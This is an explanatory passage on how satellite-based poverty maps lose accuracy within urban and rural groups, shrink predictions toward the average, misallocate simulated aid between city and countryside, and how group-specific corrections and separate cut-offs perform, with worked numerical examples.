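A map's correlation with wealth can be lower within urban or rural areas than nationally, even if its errors are no larger there. Suppose that wealth has a variance of 1 across a country, that the urban-rural difference accounts for 0.49 of it, and that the map's errors have a variance of 0.40 and average zero in each group. Nationally, the map explains 60% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. Within each group, the variance of wealth is only 0.51 but the error variance is still 0.40, so the map explains 0.11/0.51, or 22%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. The map is therefore much less useful for comparing one village with another than for comparing places across the whole country.

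The loss matters when aid is targeted by predicted wealth. Aiken and colleagues simulated programmes that chose the poorest 20% of regions on this basis. In national programmes, 54–71% of the chosen regions were actually among the poorest fifth, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The share was 46–65% in urban-only programmes and 38–73% in rural-only ones.

### Built-up land as a stand-in for wealth

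Aiken and colleagues conclude that much of the national accuracy probably comes from distinguishing urban from rural regions. Urban regions are richer on average in all ten countries, and satellite images clearly show which places are built up. In Honduras, a model that predicted only whether a region was urban ranked wealth almost as well as the model trained on wealth, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.82.

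This explanation fits some countries much better than others. In India and the United States, the urban model's correlation was about 0.25 and the wealth model's was above 0.7, so the images must have contained much more information than urban status.

The maps can also be compared with a programme that picks rural regions at random, without a map. In Colombia, 30.1% of regions are rural, and they include 88.9% of the poorest fifth. A random rural region therefore has a 59% chance (0.2 × 0.889 / 0.301) of being among the poorest fifth. That is within the range of the satellite maps, so a list of rural regions might do nearly as well there. The same calculation gives 50% for Peru and 21–35% for the other eight countries, well below the 54% of the least successful map. The maps are clearly better than a list of rural regions in those eight, though part of their advantage may come from measuring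 how built-up a place is, not just whether it counts as urban.

### The pull towards the average

In every country, the models predicted too little wealth in urban areas and too much in rural ones. Errors in these directions can arise without any imbalance in the data. Suppose that half the regions are urban with a wealth of 1, half are rural with a wealth of −1, and the images give a reading of wealth with random noise of variance 0.25. The linear prediction with the smallest squared error multiplies the reading by

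1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The average prediction is then 0.8 in urban regions and −0.8 in rural ones. Both are 0.2 too close to zero, although no other linear rule has a smaller squared error. The penalty in ridge regression moves them even closer to zero.

The groups' shares of the data determine how the error divides between them. With an ordinary intercept, a regression's errors average zero over the training data, so

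q_urban × (average urban error) + q_rural × (average rural error) = 0

where q is each group's share. In India, 94.4% of the regions are rural, so the average urban error on the training data must be about 17 times as large as the rural one. In a global model with 90% of its data from cities, the average rural error would be nine times as large as the urban one. The pull towards the average therefore falls mostly on data-poor places.

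The ranking of regions matters more than the size of the errors when choosing who gets aid. Aiken and colleagues found that the models ranked rural areas as too wealthy in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and as too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. The rankings showed no significant bias in Honduras and Indonesia.

Aiken and colleagues compared these results with artificial maps, made by adding random noise to the true wealth figures until the errors were as large as those in the satellite maps. The artificial maps usually overstated rural wealth, and by more than the satellite maps did. In the Philippines and the United States, though, the satellite maps understated rural wealth while the artificial maps overstated it. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models there treated built-up land as a sign of wealth and so missed poor people in cities.

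### Who receives the aid

The next table shows the share of aid that went to rural regions when the simulated national programmes used true wealth and when they used the satellite map.

| Country | True wealth | Satellite map | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
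| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |

Rural areas received too little aid in eight countries and too much in two. In Colombia, the difference amounts to about ten of the 243 regions chosen in each test. Nigeria's rural areas lost aid even though the map ranked them, on average, as poorer than they were, so an average over all regions can hide what happens among the poorest.

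Aiken and colleagues attribute rural areas' losses of aid to the pull towards the average, and their gains to the map missing poor urban areas. They expect the first effect to dominate where urban areas are much richer than rural ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Wealth and urban status are less correlated in Mexico and India than in the Philippines, yet rural areas in both countries lost aid. Mexico's result is harder to explain than India's, because almost none of India's poorest regions are urban and errors there could only move aid towards cities. The researchers also checked whether rural areas lost more in the random splits where the predictions were more compressed. The correlation had the expected sign in all ten countries, but only Kenya's (−0.31) was large enough to stand out from chance in 100 splits. For the second explanation, only the correlation for the United States (0.47)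 stood out from chance.

Between 29% and 46% of the chosen regions were not among the poorest fifth, but the rural share was wrong by less than five percentage points, so most of the mistakes have nothing to do with the balance between city and country. A programme could give rural areas the right share and still pay many of the wrong villages.

### Two corrections

Aiken and colleagues tried two ways to correct the urban and rural predictions. The first shifts all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that each group's average prediction matches its true average in the training data. This is like the intercept corrections described earlier, with one intercept per group. In the example above, it would add 0.2 to every urban prediction and subtract 0.2 from every rural one.

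The correction removed most of the average error in each group but barely changed accuracy, with the share of variance explained and the rank correlation each rising by 0 to 0.02. It makes rural areas look poorer relative to cities, so it increased their share of the aid in every country. That often brought the share closer to the correct level, but moved it further away in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much. In Mexico, it turned a small shortfall into an excess.

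The second correction leaves the predictions unchanged and sets separate cut-offs for rural and urban regions. If 91% of the poorest fifth of surveyed regions are rural, the programme fills 91% of its places with the rural regions that have the lowest predictions, and the rest with the urban regions that have the lowest predictions. The rural share was then statistically indistinguishable from the true share in all ten countries. This result was likely because the test split the regions at random, which gives the training and test regions nearly the same mix of rich and poor. A new country, or the same country ten years later, may have a different mix.

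Neither correction changes the order of places within the urban or the rural group, so neither helps a programme confined to one of them.

Both corrections also require knowing whether each place is urban or rural, including places without a survey. When Aiken and colleagues predicted urban status from the satellite images instead, neither correction significantly improved the balance of aid in most countries. The places that most need correcting are also the most likely to be mislabelled, because the wealth and urban predictions rely on the same images. Suppose a poor rural market centre has wide roads and large buildings, and the map predicts its wealth as 0.3 when the true value is −1. With the correct rural label, the first correction lowers the prediction to 0.1. But a model using the same images will probably label the place urban, and the correction then raises the prediction to 0.5.

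Official lists of urban places avoid this problem, but countries define "urban" differently, so a correction learned in one country may not suit another. Mexico counts a municipality as rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500, while the American classification uses a limit of 20,000 for an area's largest place. A World Bank blog describes a method that applies the same test to every country. It scatters a country's population at random 5,000 times and counts an area as urban if it is denser than chance would explain. But the method relies on a population grid, so the grid's errors in rural areas affect the results.

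### Unsurveyed areas in East Africa

Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied the harder task of predicting welfare in parts of East Africa that a survey had not reached. Their models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They tended to underestimate it in wealthier, more urban or more economically diverse places.

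The errors run in the same direction as in the ten countries, which is what the pull towards the average would produce. Ru and colleagues also tried spatial regression and spatial machine-learning methods, which account for location. These improved accuracy overall, but only marginally where the models had done worst. Missing inputs could explain this, so Ru and colleagues recommend more representative surveys and better satellite measures of poverty, especially for poor and rural areas.

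### Towns that are poorer than the countryside

The analysis so far divides places into urban and rural, which may hide the places where a map does most harm. *Sub-Saharan Towns Poorer Than Countryside* (Mann, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that, across 13 sub-Saharan countries, real spending in towns of average size was 10% lower than in rural areas and the poverty rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. Many people may live in such towns. Sub-Saharan Africa has more than 15,000 towns, according to RNA News' *Sub-Saharan Africa’s Growing Cities Offer Path to Millions of New Jobs* (2026), which describes a World Bank report.

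This is consistent with the usual finding that urban areas are richer, because large cities can raise the urban average even when the towns are poorer than the countryside. A World Bank comparison of 16 sub-Saharan countries found less poverty in urban areas than in rural ones, even after allowing for higher living costs, and the least in the densest areas.

A model that treats buildings as a sign of wealth can overestimate how well off towns are. Suppose that buildings cover 10% of the land in the countryside, 30% in towns and 60% in cities, and that spending is 100, 90 and 150 respectively. A straight line fitted to the countryside and the cities rises by one unit of spending for each percentage point of building cover, so it predicts 120 for the towns. That is a third too high, and it makes the towns look richer than the countryside when they are actually the poorest places. Nobody appears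 to have measured this error on a real map, and a flexible model trained on enough surveyed towns could learn to avoid it.

| Place | True spending | Map | Map after correcting urban and rural averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Towns | 90 | 120 | 105 |
| Cities | 150 | 150 | 135 |

The last column shows the result if a later survey covers towns and they make up half of the urban places. The true urban average is then 120 and the predicted one 135, so the correction lowers every urban prediction by 15. Towns still look richer than the countryside, and the predictions for cities, which were right before, are now too low. This happens even if every place is labelled correctly, because "urban" covers both cities and towns, which need different corrections. Separate corrections for cities, towns and countryside would remove the error.

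Separate cut-offs would work better here, even with only two groups. If the survey shows that a certain number of urban places are among the poorest, the programme selects that number of urban places, starting with the lowest predictions, and these are the towns.

The choice of wealth measure could hide the problem. The finding about towns concerns spending, while eight of the ten countries in the test by Aiken and colleagues used indices of possessions. Mexico's index counts electricity, hot water and internet access, which may be easier to get in a town. VoxDev describes a study of several African countries in which public goods, health and other amenities were at least as good in urban areas as in rural ones. A town could therefore score higher than a village on possessions while its residents spend less. A model trained on such an index would look accurate when tested against the same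 index, but using it to target aid at people with low spending would send the aid to the wrong places.

Maps that track poverty over time have a related weakness, because a model that treats buildings as a sign of wealth would probably show urban growth as falling poverty. But research described in the World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty* found that urbanisation has reduced poverty unevenly across 154 economies. The weakness would probably affect maps of sub-Saharan Africa, where a report described by RNA News projects 748 million more urban residents between 2025 and 2050.

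### From the test to a decision

An agency planning a national programme can start with the best map available and a list of cities, towns and rural areas that does not come from the same images. It then needs a small new survey of places drawn at random from each of the three groups that measures the kind of poverty the programme is meant to address. If the map's errors have a standard deviation of 0.65, in units where wealth has a standard deviation of 1, surveying 60 towns would give the average error in towns to within about 0.16, and surveying 20 would give it to within about 0.28. That is enough to detect a large error like the one in the example, but not to rank individual towns.

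If the average errors differ between the groups, setting a separate cut-off for each group is the safer correction for choosing who receives aid, provided the survey also gives a good estimate of how many of the poorest places are in each group. Correcting each group's average is more useful for publishing regional statistics, where the predicted values themselves matter.

A programme confined to cities, like the one in Malawi, needs a stricter test, because a map's national accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy within cities. In the simulations, 35% to 54% of the urban regions chosen were not among the poorest fifth of urban regions. With errors that common, the agency could use the map to decide where to send interviewers, then use the interviews to decide whom to pay.
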